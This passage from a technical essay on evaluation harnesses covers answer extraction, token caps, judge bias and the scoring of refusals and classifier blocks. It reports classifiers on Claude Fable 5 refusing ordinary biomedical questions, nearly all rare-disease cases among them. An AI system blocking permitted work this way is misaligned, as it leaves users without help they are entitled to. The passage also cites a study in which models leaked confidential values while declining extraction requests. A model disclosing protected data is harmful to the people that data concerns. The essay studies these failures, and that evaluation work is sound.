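xFinder was also poor at spotting contradictions. Molfese and colleagues collected 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option but whose last line named another, as in the Venus figurine example. The larger xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. Whether that is an error depends on the harness. If its rule is that the last stated answer counts, an extractor that returns "Africa" has done its job. It is harder to defend the result on another 1,000 replies, which argued for several options. There, the extractor flagged 10.9%.

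In answer regeneration, a method from Jo and colleagues, the tested model receives the question and its earlier reply, followed by "Answer:", and states its choice again. On MMLU this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82.1% under the best extraction rule to 87.1%, and the other four models gained between 1.2 and 4.0 points. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which the researchers take as a sign that the new ranking is more accurate. That is weak evidence, because it assumes that larger models are better, so a correct ranking that broke the pattern would be judged less accurate.

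Regeneration could also give the model a second chance to solve the question. To see how much the choice of model matters, Jo and colleagues had other models do the last step. Gemma 3 1B got 86.9% on MMLU when it read Qwen3-32B's replies, far more than such a small model could score unaided. It must have been mostly taking its answers from those replies, so the higher score does seem to reflect better extraction.

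The result was different for R1-Llama-8B, a weaker model. Its replies scored 68.8% when it regenerated the answers itself, 67.5% when Gemma 3 1B did so and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, probably supplied some answers itself, perhaps in the 6.7% of replies where R1-Llama-8B never finished its reasoning. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps, which avoids outside help but still gives the model a second chance to answer.

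A judge given the reference answer compares two answers instead of finding one. It has less reason to solve the problem, but it can still fail badly. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Jo and colleagues had several models grade the same replies from Qwen3-32B. The score was 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as the grader, 49.5% with Qwen3-14B and 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B. Differences in judgment about trivia can hardly explain the 46-point gap between the two Qwen3 graders, which are closely related. The harness also has to parse each grader's verdict, and parsing failures may have caused the gap.

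Other tests of judges that see the reference answer had much better results. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen-3 14B agreed with the reference labels on 98.6% of MMLU replies, compared with 88.1% for pattern matching. They also trained a much smaller judge, with 210 million parameters, that classifies replies as correct or incorrect without writing any text. It agreed with the labels on 97.7% of replies in multiple-choice tests (88.8% for pattern matching), 89.2% in passage extraction (73.0%) and 93.9% in maths (87.3%). The same large judge produced the labels used to train and test it, so it may have learned some of that judge's mistakes, but the human check suggests that these were few.

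Using patterns first and calling the judge only when they find nothing saves a lot of computing, but on multiple-choice tests it raised agreement only from 88.8% to 90.5%. Most of the errors were in replies where the pattern found an answer but the match then failed, so these replies never went to the judge.

These results differ from the TriviaQA ones, which suggests that a judge needs to be tested on each benchmark before anyone relies on it there. Comparing the grades with a few hundred human labels would have revealed a grader that marks nearly everything wrong.

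### Whether format belongs in the score

There is a good case for failing replies in the wrong format. If a program reads the model's output, a correct answer it can't parse is useless, and a tool call with a missing bracket does nothing. Accepting such errors would overstate how well the model works in such a product. The format instruction was also part of the prompt, so a model that didn't follow it did not fully do what the user asked.

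Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important skill, but argue that it shouldn't distort a measure of knowledge or mathematical reasoning. Someone reading an MMLU score wants to know what the model knows about law or biology. A parsing failure on Llama-3 70B's MATH replies is almost no evidence about the model's mathematical ability, and a person using a chatbot would usually understand the same replies.

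The second argument seems stronger for general benchmarks, whose formats exist mainly to make replies easier to score automatically. A developer whose software needs a particular format should test that format, because failure rates vary so much between tasks that compliance with "Final answer:" is weak evidence of compliance with any other format.

Separating the scores afterwards doesn't remove every effect of the format, because the instruction can change how the model reaches its answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared three prompts and judged the replies by meaning. On GSM8K, the models averaged 43.1% when the prompt allowed only the final answer line and 73.6% when it let them reason first, the same as with no format instruction. The strict prompt had stopped them from showing their working, and judging by meaning couldn't recover the lost answers. On HotpotQA, which asks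 questions about supplied passages, the models scored lower even when they could reason first, with 71.0% against 82.4% with no format instruction. That prompt required an exact quotation from the passage, which may be harder than answering the question.

clembench, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Potsdam introduced in 2023, reports rule-following and quality separately for conversations. Models play dialogue games while a program checks their messages. In Taboo, one player describes a word for another to guess, and play ends if the describer uses the word itself. This rule clearly belongs in the test, since the game would be pointless without it. The players must also start their messages with labels such as "CLUE:", which are there so that the program can read them.

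The benchmark reports the percentage of games that a model played to the end by the rules, and the average quality of play in those games on a scale from 0 to 100. It then combines them:

clemscore = (percentage played × quality) / 100

In a hypothetical example, one model completes 60% of its games with a quality score of 70, and another completes 84% with a quality score of 50. Multiplying the two figures gives both models a clemscore of 42, which doesn't show that they need different fixes. A developer might raise the first model's score with clearer instructions or a more forgiving parser, while the second model needs to play better.

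The clemscore formula resembles the one for raw accuracy, which is the share of replies that can be scored times the accuracy on those replies. But clembench averages each factor over the games before multiplying, so the result can differ from the average score with unfinished rounds counted as zero. Suppose a model completes every round of one game with a quality of 50, and half the rounds of another with a quality of 100. On average it completes 75% of rounds with a quality of 75, for a clemscore of 56.25. If each unfinished round counted as zero, both games would score 50. Quality also covers only completed rounds, so a model that breaks the rules mostly in difficult rounds will look like a better player than it is.

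## Replies that are too long

A reply can also lack an answer because it ended too early. The harness normally receives a stop reason along with the text. Commonly, "stop" means the model finished by itself, and "length" means it reached the token cap. A harness that ignores this field can't distinguish a model that finished without giving an answer from one that reached the cap first.

The token cap limits the length of a single reply. The context limit, the most text a model can process at once, applies to the prompt and reply together, so it leaves less room for each reply as a conversation grows. A turn limit restricts the number of exchanges or tool calls. In the study of changing user goals, for example, some coding agents reached a limit of 100 calls.

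Reasoning models are especially likely to hit the token cap because they write out their working before they answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Luv Verma's handbook on training language models, this usually happens when someone copies a cap from a test of models that answered directly. The model reaches the cap mid-reasoning, and the harness finds no answer and gives a score of zero.

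In the snowball problem, a reply cut off after "8 melt each hour, so he gains 12 an" needs only one more division to reach the answer, but it scores the same as an empty reply. A flexible extraction rule would take 12 as the final answer, which is wrong, so the truncation would also lower answered-only accuracy.

### Accuracy at a given cap

If t is the share of replies that a cap of b tokens truncates, then

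accuracy at cap b = (1 − t) × accuracy of finished replies + t × accuracy of truncated replies

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, applied this formula to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that can answer with or without a block of reasoning ("thinking" mode). On GSM8K, with thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of replies finished and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the truncated replies, 31.8% were correct. The overall accuracy was therefore

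0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

Truncated replies could be marked correct because the extractor searched the unfinished text for a boxed or otherwise marked answer and, if it found none, took the last number. If the harness had given every truncated reply zero, accuracy would have been 37.0%, about 20 points lower.

With more room, the model's score would probably fall between 31.8% and 99.0%, because the replies that finish early tend to be on easier problems and many of the truncated ones are on problems it could solve. Without thinking, the model scored 93.1% at the same 512-token cap, using 152 tokens on average. With thinking on, it caught up only at a cap of 2,048 tokens. If both modes scored about 93% at that cap, roughly 90% of the replies truncated at 512 tokens must have become correct.

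A tight cap can also make a larger model look worse than a smaller one. At 512 tokens with thinking on, the 27B Qwen3.5 scored 18.4% because only 0.7% of its replies finished, while the 8B model scored 56.9%. With thinking off, the 27B model scored 95.5%.

### Raising the cap

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and changed only the token cap.

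| Token cap | Correct | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of replies finished, yet 51.55% were correct. So at least 10.7 points of that score came from truncated replies, probably ones that stated the answer and kept writing. A harness that failed every reply with the stop reason "length" would have marked those correct answers wrong.

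The same cap can have very different effects on the same model and test. Nie and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a 256-token cap. With thinking off, it scored 87.5%, 36 points higher than in Verma's sweep, and finished 88.8% of its replies. Verma's sweep seems to have had thinking off too, since a separate run with thinking on scored only 8.4% at that cap. The prompts may explain the gap, if those used by Nie and colleagues led to shorter replies.

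Verma recommends using a small held-out sample to choose the cap on reply length, raising it until almost no replies reach it and the score stops improving. A report should give the cap, the typical and longest reply lengths, the share of replies that reached the cap, and the stopping conditions.

Harder problems need a much higher token cap. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lowered the cap for Qwen3-4B from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 on four reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of replies hit the cap. On the competition maths sets AIME and AMC, practically all replies hit it.

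Counting truncated replies as wrong can also distort the pattern of results within a test. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tested GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, on adding binary numbers of increasing length. Depending on the input format, 3% to 25% of its replies ran out of tokens, most often on medium-length numbers. The researchers counted these replies as wrong, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers grew. Excluding them would have raised accuracy at some lengths by up to 58 percentage points, but would not have changed the model's grade on any task.

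### Getting an answer from unfinished reasoning

When a reply is cut off, a harness can make the model answer from the reasoning it has written so far instead of marking the reply as a failure. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this by appending the marker that normally comes before the answer. Every reply then has an answer, but some answers follow incomplete reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a small Qwen3 model reached the length cap in 41.9% of cases when trained with one method and 35.5% when trained with another. The paper treats its comparison of the methods as descriptive because the results depend on both the quality of the answers and how often the cap interrupted the reasoning.

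Nie and colleagues instead passed the unfinished reasoning to a second call with its own token limit. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, this method scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% when reasoning and answer shared a cap of 4,096 tokens. The gain can't be attributed to the second call alone, because their system first let the model answer easier problems without thinking.

Partial reasoning can also lower a model's score. *Broken Chains* (2026) gave four models only a fraction of the tokens they needed for AIME problems. With 10% of those tokens, the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek solved none of the problems, while Grok still solved 83%. Gemini solved 17% with truncated reasoning and 67% with no reasoning. Forcing an answer therefore tests how well a model performs when interrupted, which evidently varies widely between models.

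### Rankings that change with the cap

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models with replies capped at 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They scored a reply as wrong if it reached the cap before giving a final answer. The table shows the leading model at four of the caps.

| Test | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
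|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

The abstract describes significant reversals on all three tests, but the evidence is clear only for GSM8K. GPT-OSS's final lead on MATH-500 could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and its final lead on GPQA-Diamond is two questions. LLaMA-3 8B scored 21.2% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably led there because more of its replies finished within the length limit.

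The researchers counted the results in three ways. Counting all questions, with truncated replies marked wrong, measures whether a model can answer within the cap, and it penalises models that write at length. Counting only the replies that a model finished inflates its accuracy, because models usually finish easier questions, and it also compares models on different questions. Counting only the questions that every model finished compares models on the same questions, but it can leave few of them, and those are probably easier than average. On GPQA-Diamond with a cap of 4,096 tokens, only 71 of 198 questions remained, mainly because Qwen-3 32B hit the cap on 59.7% of the full set. LLaMA-3.3 70B hit it on 0.5%.

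With replies capped at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored highest on MATH-500 when all items were counted, but Qwen-3 32B scored highest, at 86.7%, on the items that every model finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute GPT-OSS's lead on all items to its finishing more replies, and they consider both measures legitimate. GPT-OSS also led on GSM8K at the same cap, and it kept that lead, 95.9% to 93.2%, on the 1,264 problems that every model finished.

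They also report that some answers changed from right to wrong as the cap rose, even among finished replies, and attribute this to overthinking. That explanation is doubtful. The cap isn't normally part of the model's input, and the researchers set the temperature to 0, so a reply that finishes in 300 tokens under a cap of 512 should be identical under a cap of 4,096. Unless the prompt mentioned the cap, the changes more likely came from the serving software. Verma found that switching one component of a serving engine changed the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts, even without random sampling. If similar variation affected this study, some of the smaller differences in ranking could also be noise.

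### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a widely reported argument about whether a harness had wrongly counted long answers as failures of reasoning. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles at increasing sizes and used a simulator to check every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per reply. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which the researchers took as evidence that the models lacked generalisable reasoning.

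Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came mainly from the design of the test. Much of the argument concerns Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Both sides accept that the shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

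The critics then argued that the lists were too long for the token cap. Their comment, dated 10 June 2025, assumes 5 tokens per move and a reply that repeats the full sequence at every step:

tokens ≈ 5 × (2^N − 1)² + C

where C is an unspecified constant. They concluded that 64,000 tokens would allow 7 or 8 disks, close to where the models failed. But their own formula gives 80,645 tokens for 7 disks even if C is zero, so the limit should have been 6.

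Squaring the number of moves is a much bigger error. Apple's prompt required one complete list of moves in the final answer, and the length of that list is proportional to the number of moves. The prompt also required a full list for each solution the model explored while thinking, so a reply could contain several lists, but far fewer than one per move. The table uses a fairly generous 10 tokens per move for a single list.

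| Disks | Moves | One list, at 10 tokens per move | Critics' formula, with C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 19,845 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 335 million |

A list for 8 disks takes up about 4% of the cap, so the cap can't explain a collapse at that size. The critics' objection is stronger for the largest puzzles, because on these assumptions a list for 13 disks doesn't fit, and one for 12 fits only if the model writes it once. Shojaee and colleagues later removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

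The position of the first mistake is also evidence against truncation. A model that ran out of room would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the cap directly in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models puzzles with up to 8 disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No reply reached the limit, but accuracy still collapsed. They ran each test only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept replies short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request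 from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks.

The critics were right about River Crossing. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's harness marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from the revised paper. They argue that their finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves.

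Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, so success with 100 pairs and a four-person boat doesn't show that the model could solve the harder versions with a smaller boat.

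Opus and Lawsen also argued that models sometimes chose to stop. They quote a reply to a Tower of Hanoi problem that stopped "to avoid making this too long". In a blog post, Goedecke describes DeepSeek-R1 deciding almost immediately that listing 1,023 moves by hand was "impossible". The stop reason wouldn't show this, because the model ended the reply itself. Such replies could account for some failures on large puzzles, but they don't explain move lists with an illegal move near the start. Shojaee and colleagues also filtered out replies that didn't follow the requested format, which may have removed some that stopped early.

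The critics instead asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but give no figures and acknowledge that they ran too few trials for a strong conclusion. The result suggests that the models knew the standard method. Shojaee and colleagues were also testing whether models could carry it out, and found that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

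A model can know the method and still fail, because a single illegal move ruins the solution. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of solving N disks = p^(2^N − 1)

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles. Under this formula, that implies a p of about 99.3%, which would give success rates of 81% with 5 disks and 3% with 9. An error rate below 1% per move can therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Models were given a simple algorithm for a version of the puzzle, and the fall in their accuracy was consistent with a build-up of small random errors.

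A constant error rate doesn't explain all the failures, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The errors didn't come from random sampling either, since DeepSeek-R1 failed at a smaller puzzle size when Shojaee and colleagues set its temperature to zero. On the whole, the evidence shows that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure, which is a real limitation but a narrower one than an inability to reason.

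### Newer models on long puzzles

Newer models still run into similar limits when they work without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and found that accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found the same drop on a different task with OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus, although letting the models run code largely prevented it. The paper rules out failed requests as the cause because every request on the hardest problems completed. But a completed request can still return a truncated reply, so the stop reasons would be better evidence.

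Models can solve much longer puzzles when the work is split into short replies. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by handling each move separately. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces swap places. The models in the Apple study had failed on puzzles needing about 24 moves. With the strategy in the prompt and a system that looked several moves ahead and took votes, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles needing 323 moves in 80% of runs. Each solution took roughly 43 million tokens, so the result reflects the whole system more than what the model can do in one reply.

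### Long replies in later turns

In a conversation, a long reply can cause trouble even if it finishes. If each user message has m tokens and each reply has r, the prompt on turn k contains

k × m + (k − 1) × r tokens

For example, suppose the context limit is 32,000 tokens and each user message is 100 tokens long. A model that writes 6,000 tokens per reply would start its sixth turn with 30,600 tokens in the prompt, leaving room for only 1,400. A model that writes 600 tokens per reply would still have 28,400 left. The first model could fail the sixth question because its first five replies used up most of the context, even with a generous token cap. A harness that removes old reasoning from the history would avoid most of this problem.

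Performance can also suffer before the context is full. Pushkin and Abbé compared writing a whole solution in one reply with making each move in a separate call that contained only the current position. Separate calls generally worked better. They attribute most of the benefit to isolating the steps, and less to the shorter context, so a model's earlier work may matter more than the number of tokens it takes up. On larger puzzles, however, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make several moves before each restart, which suggests that some recent history can help.

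Su and colleagues also had models make one move at a time, but kept the full list of earlier moves in the prompt. The models started failing at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole solution in one reply, often because they got stuck in loops.

### Judges that reward length

A token cap can only lower a long reply's score, but a judge model may raise it. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judge models compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge picked a winner, although the winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. This alone doesn't prove bias, because the longer summary may contain useful information that the shorter one omits.

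*Judging the Judges* (2026) used two tests to separate length from quality. One compared a reply with an expanded version that was no better, and the other compared a complete reply with a truncated one. In the results below, a positive padding score means the judge preferred the expanded version.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Chose the complete reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Llama | +0.44 | 88% |
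| Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude | −0.12 | 96% |

Three of these judges favoured padded replies, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. All four could usually recognise a complete reply, so the bias doesn't mean they ignored quality. Still, the choice of judge can decide whether a wordy model gets an advantage.

A developer can check a judge for this bias using pairs in which people have already chosen the better reply. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

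judge's accuracy when the better reply is longer − judge's accuracy when it is shorter

A judge that is right 85% of the time when the better reply is longer and 65% of the time when it is shorter has a length bias of 20 points. This bias could be hard to see in the judge's overall accuracy if the better reply is usually the longer one.

Another approach is to match the lengths of the two replies before judging them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this, a variant of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca. Matching lengths removes much of the advantage of padding, but it also hides whether one model normally takes three times as many words to say the same thing, which users may care about.

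## Refusals and blocked replies

A reply can also lack an answer because the model declined to give one or other software blocked it. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do the task. A block happens when a separate safety classifier stops the request or the reply, so the tested model's answer never reaches the harness. A fallback is a reply that another model supplies after a block. An abstention is a reply in which the model declines because it isn't sure enough of the answer.

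Suppose a question asks which receptor a certain virus uses to enter human cells. "I can't help with questions about viruses" is a refusal, while "I'm not sure which receptor it uses" is an abstention. If a classifier blocks the question, the harness may receive an empty reply or a full answer from an older fallback model. The refusal, the abstention and the empty reply all score zero under raw accuracy. The fallback model's answer can get full marks, even though the tested model didn't write it.

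### How a harness detects each case

The quickest check is the stop reason, which also shows whether a reply reached the token cap. Anthropic's API returns the stop reason "refusal" both when a classifier blocks a request and when the model declines. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that a separate category field identifies the classifier responsible, such as "bio" or "cyber". That field can be empty, in which case the harness can't distinguish a block from a refusal.

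A model can also decline in ordinary text that ends normally, so some harnesses search replies for phrases such as "I can't help with". A fixed list will miss some refusals because their wording varies. In a 2026 study by Meta's Oversight Board, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, some models declined in a few words without explanation, and others cited legal, policy or safety reasons. A list can also flag a reply that isn't a refusal, such as "I can't help with your own dosage, but the textbook answer is C."

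A judge model can recognise more wordings of a refusal, but how it classifies a reply depends on the definition in its instructions. The classifier in *Lost in Conversation*, for example, would put an honest abstention and a safety refusal in the same class. Abstentions are much easier to identify when the reply format has a place for them. In *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a set of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, models fill in fixed fields and have an explicit way to decline.

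To detect a fallback, the harness needs a record of which model answered. Anthropic's API marks the point in a reply where one model takes over from another, but only on the turn where the block happened. Later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model without a marker. In a five-turn test with a block on the second turn, a harness that relied only on markers would credit the last three replies to the wrong model. Bricken and colleagues recommend instead checking the usage record, which lists the model behind every attempt.

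Inspect, the evaluation harness of the UK's AI Security Institute, keeps this record for every test item. But according to *Fallbacks*, part of Inspect's documentation, the API reports why a classifier blocked a request only if no fallback model then answered it.

Without a fallback, Inspect by default sends the refusal to the scorer, which typically gives it zero. The documentation warns that a refusal scored this way is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". A developer can have Inspect raise an error instead. If the developer applies that setting to the whole evaluation, Inspect also raises an error when a judge model refuses to grade a reply.

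### Refusals that give away the answer

A model can refuse a request and still disclose the information. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) gave models a trade certificate, told them to keep the companies' identities confidential, and then sent requests designed to extract those identities. Of 895 replies, 52 disclosed a protected value. In 27 of those 52, the model quoted the value while declining the request.

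A model may try to decline a request but still reveal the protected value in its reply. A harness that searches only for refusal phrases would label this reply safe, and one that searches only for the value would miss the attempt to decline. The harness needs separate labels for whether the model declined and whether the value appeared. The second label is easy to add because the harness already has the string to search for.

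The 27 cases don't show how often refusals leak, since that would require the total number of refusals. Most of the leaks came from a few of the nine model configurations, and three configurations never leaked. Lee and Lee planned 900 trials but excluded five in which another model answered a task sent to a Claude Fable model. A harness that didn't check which model replied would have counted those five trials.

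### How evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company hadn't released to the public, but adds classifiers that screen for cybersecurity, biology and other sensitive subjects. Bricken and colleagues describe these safeguards as deliberately conservative and acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The API returned a refusal unless the caller had asked for a fallback. Anyone testing the model had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or together with the fallback model.

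Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked the combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 64.9. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, the pair scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8 alone. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of these questions. If it got them right at its usual rate of just under 46%, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still have led with every blocked question counted as wrong.

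Vals AI, another testing company, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity. The company published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

| Vals AI result | Opus 4.8's answers count | Refusals count as failures |
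|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 93.18% (2nd) | 55.56% (94th) |

If both sets of scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.62% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. These answers make up about two in five of the correct answers counted in Fable 5's higher score.

The index fell by only 0.22 points because GPQA-Diamond has almost no weight in it. The score on that test fell by 37.62 points, and counting refusals as failures can't raise the score on any other test, so GPQA-Diamond's weight can be at most 0.22 / 37.62, or 0.6%. Even with a tenth of the weight, that fall alone would have lowered the index by less than 4 points. The index is a reasonable guide for someone choosing a model for the work it covers, but it isn't useful for judging whether Fable 5 will answer a science question.

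Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, separates the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those that classifiers diverted to Opus 4.8, sometimes partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. Over all tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

This separation is the most informative of the three approaches because it compares models on tasks that Fable 5 did. The figures are slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. If every refused task went to Opus 4.8, the combined score would be 21.0%, but a combined score of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks did. The differences between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are also small and could be noise. Newer models have passed both, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% on the leaderboard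 in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, didn't run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. Using the model meant letting Anthropic keep prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions.

### Refusals on biomedical tests

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Fable 5 through the API without a fallback. They counted a reply as a refusal if the stop reason or a fixed list of phrases indicated one. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the outcomes were:

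| Outcome on MedQA | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1,015 |
| Wrong | 36 |
| Refused | 222 |
| Total | 1,273 |

The two accuracies are therefore

raw accuracy = 1,015 / 1,273 = 79.7%

answered-only accuracy = 1,015 / 1,051 = 96.6%

The older Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% and GPT-5 scored 96.0%, both with almost no refusals. Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5, is very unlikely to know much less medicine than Opus 4.8, even though its raw accuracy alone would give that impression. The three comparison models each answered at least 179 of the 222 refused questions correctly, so most of those questions were easy ones that Fable 5 could probably have answered too.

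Fable 5's advantage over the other models is much less clear than Okonkwo and colleagues suggest. They compare its accuracy on the 1,051 questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all 1,273. On those 1,051 questions, GPT-5 could have scored anywhere from about 95% to 99%. Comparing the models on the same questions would have settled this, and they had the data to do it.

The refusals also changed the mix of questions that counted toward the score. Step 1, the part of the licensing exam that covers basic science, made up 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the rest. The answered-only score therefore covers more clinical questions than basic-science ones.

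The ranking on MedXpertQA, a harder set of specialist questions, was more robust to how refusals are scored. Fable 5 refused 12.4% of the text questions and still had the highest raw accuracy, at 57.7% against 54.6% for GPT-5. Scoring the refusals separately can only widen that lead.

On RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases from lists of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases (99.4%). One more reply couldn't be parsed, which left six scored replies. The paper reports that the top diagnosis was right in 0.36% of cases. This matches 4 correct out of all 1,122 cases, so it is raw accuracy. The paper describes the figure as based on the six scored replies, but no fraction of six equals 0.36%. Answered-only accuracy would be 4 out of 6, or 67%. Neither figure is useful for judging how well Fable 5 diagnoses rare diseases.

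The researchers sent the 1,115 refused cases again with different wording, and 1,011 were refused again. Fable 5 answered the other 104, and its top diagnosis was right in 39.4% of them, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models on the full benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that these 104 cases are not a representative sample. They also sent each request only once per wording, so some of the 104 might have been answered on a second attempt with the original prompt.

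Most of the refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues report for Fable 5 in biomedicine look like blocks by a classifier. Every refusal on RareBench came back empty, as did 266 of the 305 on the MedXpertQA text questions. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the classifier apparently cut the reply off after the model had begun to answer. The paper concludes that the model's "willingness to engage" is its main limit in biomedicine, but willingness seems to have had little to do with most of these refusals.

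Anthropic's release documentation had led the researchers to expect that refused requests would go to Opus 4.8, and they were puzzled that none did. According to Bricken and colleagues' guide, every API call has to request the fallback separately, which would explain this. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the biology classifier had caused the refusals, because it was supposed to target weapons-related content and they were asking about ordinary medicine. Anthropic later confirmed that the classifier had covered far more than weapons-related content.

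### Scores that change with the classifier

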